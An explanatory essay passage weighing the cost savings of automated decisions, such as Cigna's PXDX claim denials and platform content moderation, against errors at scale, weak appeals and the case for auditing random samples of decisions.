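Cost is a legitimate reason to automate a decision. If doctors had spent ten minutes on each of the roughly 5 million claims that Cigna's PXDX seems to have handled in two months, Cigna would have needed about 2,500 of them. They would have spent nearly all their time approving routine bills instead of treating patients, and physicians would have waited longer to be paid.

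Automation also makes some services possible by lowering the cost of each decision. No insurer could afford a $200 review of every $20 claim, and few websites could let strangers post for free if they had to pay someone to read every post first. Without automation, small businesses and people with small claims would lose the most, because their cases aren't worth an expert's time.

Software also makes the same decision in identical cases. Two tired reviewers may disagree about the same post, and one reviewer may judge it differently at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. The classifier in Anthropic's test blocked dangerous commands at the same rate regardless of session length. When people already approve almost everything, replacing them with a good classifier can make decisions safer as well as cheaper.

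### Errors at scale and weak appeals

The same consistency means that software that applies a rule wrongly puts every case of that kind at risk, whereas one reviewer in 100 who misunderstands the rule puts about 1% at risk. Even a low error rate affects many people. According to Trujillo and colleagues, TikTok reports that 97.6% of the posts its moderation systems flag break the rules. If that rate applied to all 169 million actions that TikTok took on its own initiative and reported to the database in the second half of 2025, about 4 million would have been mistakes, or 22,000 a day.

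Companies usually defend automated decisions by saying that people can appeal. In the EU, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions over two years and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Platforms therefore corrected almost 50 million decisions only because somebody complained. The 30% figure can't be applied to all decisions, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case.

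Users can also take a dispute to an independent body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies overturned 52% of the decisions by Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the cases they closed, but they reviewed only about 1,800 disputes. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, reports that in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts, platforms are unable or unwilling to provide the content it needs for an independent review.

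Appeals correct fewer mistakes when the amounts are small. If, hypothetically, 10% of the 300,000 PXDX denials were wrong and 5% of those patients appealed, the rate Cigna expected, appeals would correct at most 1,500 of the 30,000 mistakes. ProPublica describes a physician who appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for his vitamin D test. Cigna first upheld the denial because he had no earlier record of a deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An outside reviewer decided in his favor seven months after the test.

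Companies could find many of these errors without waiting for complaints. To estimate an error rate of around 10% to within one percentage point, doctors would need to review about 3,500 randomly chosen denials. At ten minutes each, that would take roughly 580 hours, compared with 50,000 hours to review all 300,000. If the doctors found a faulty rule, the company could correct it and use the same software to find and pay every claim the rule had wrongly denied.

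Checking a random sample of decisions works for unpaid bills and deleted posts because the company can correct those mistakes later. Checking a sample from a list of people to bomb would show commanders how often the system was wrong, but not which of the remaining names were mistakes, so analysts would still have to check every name before a strike.
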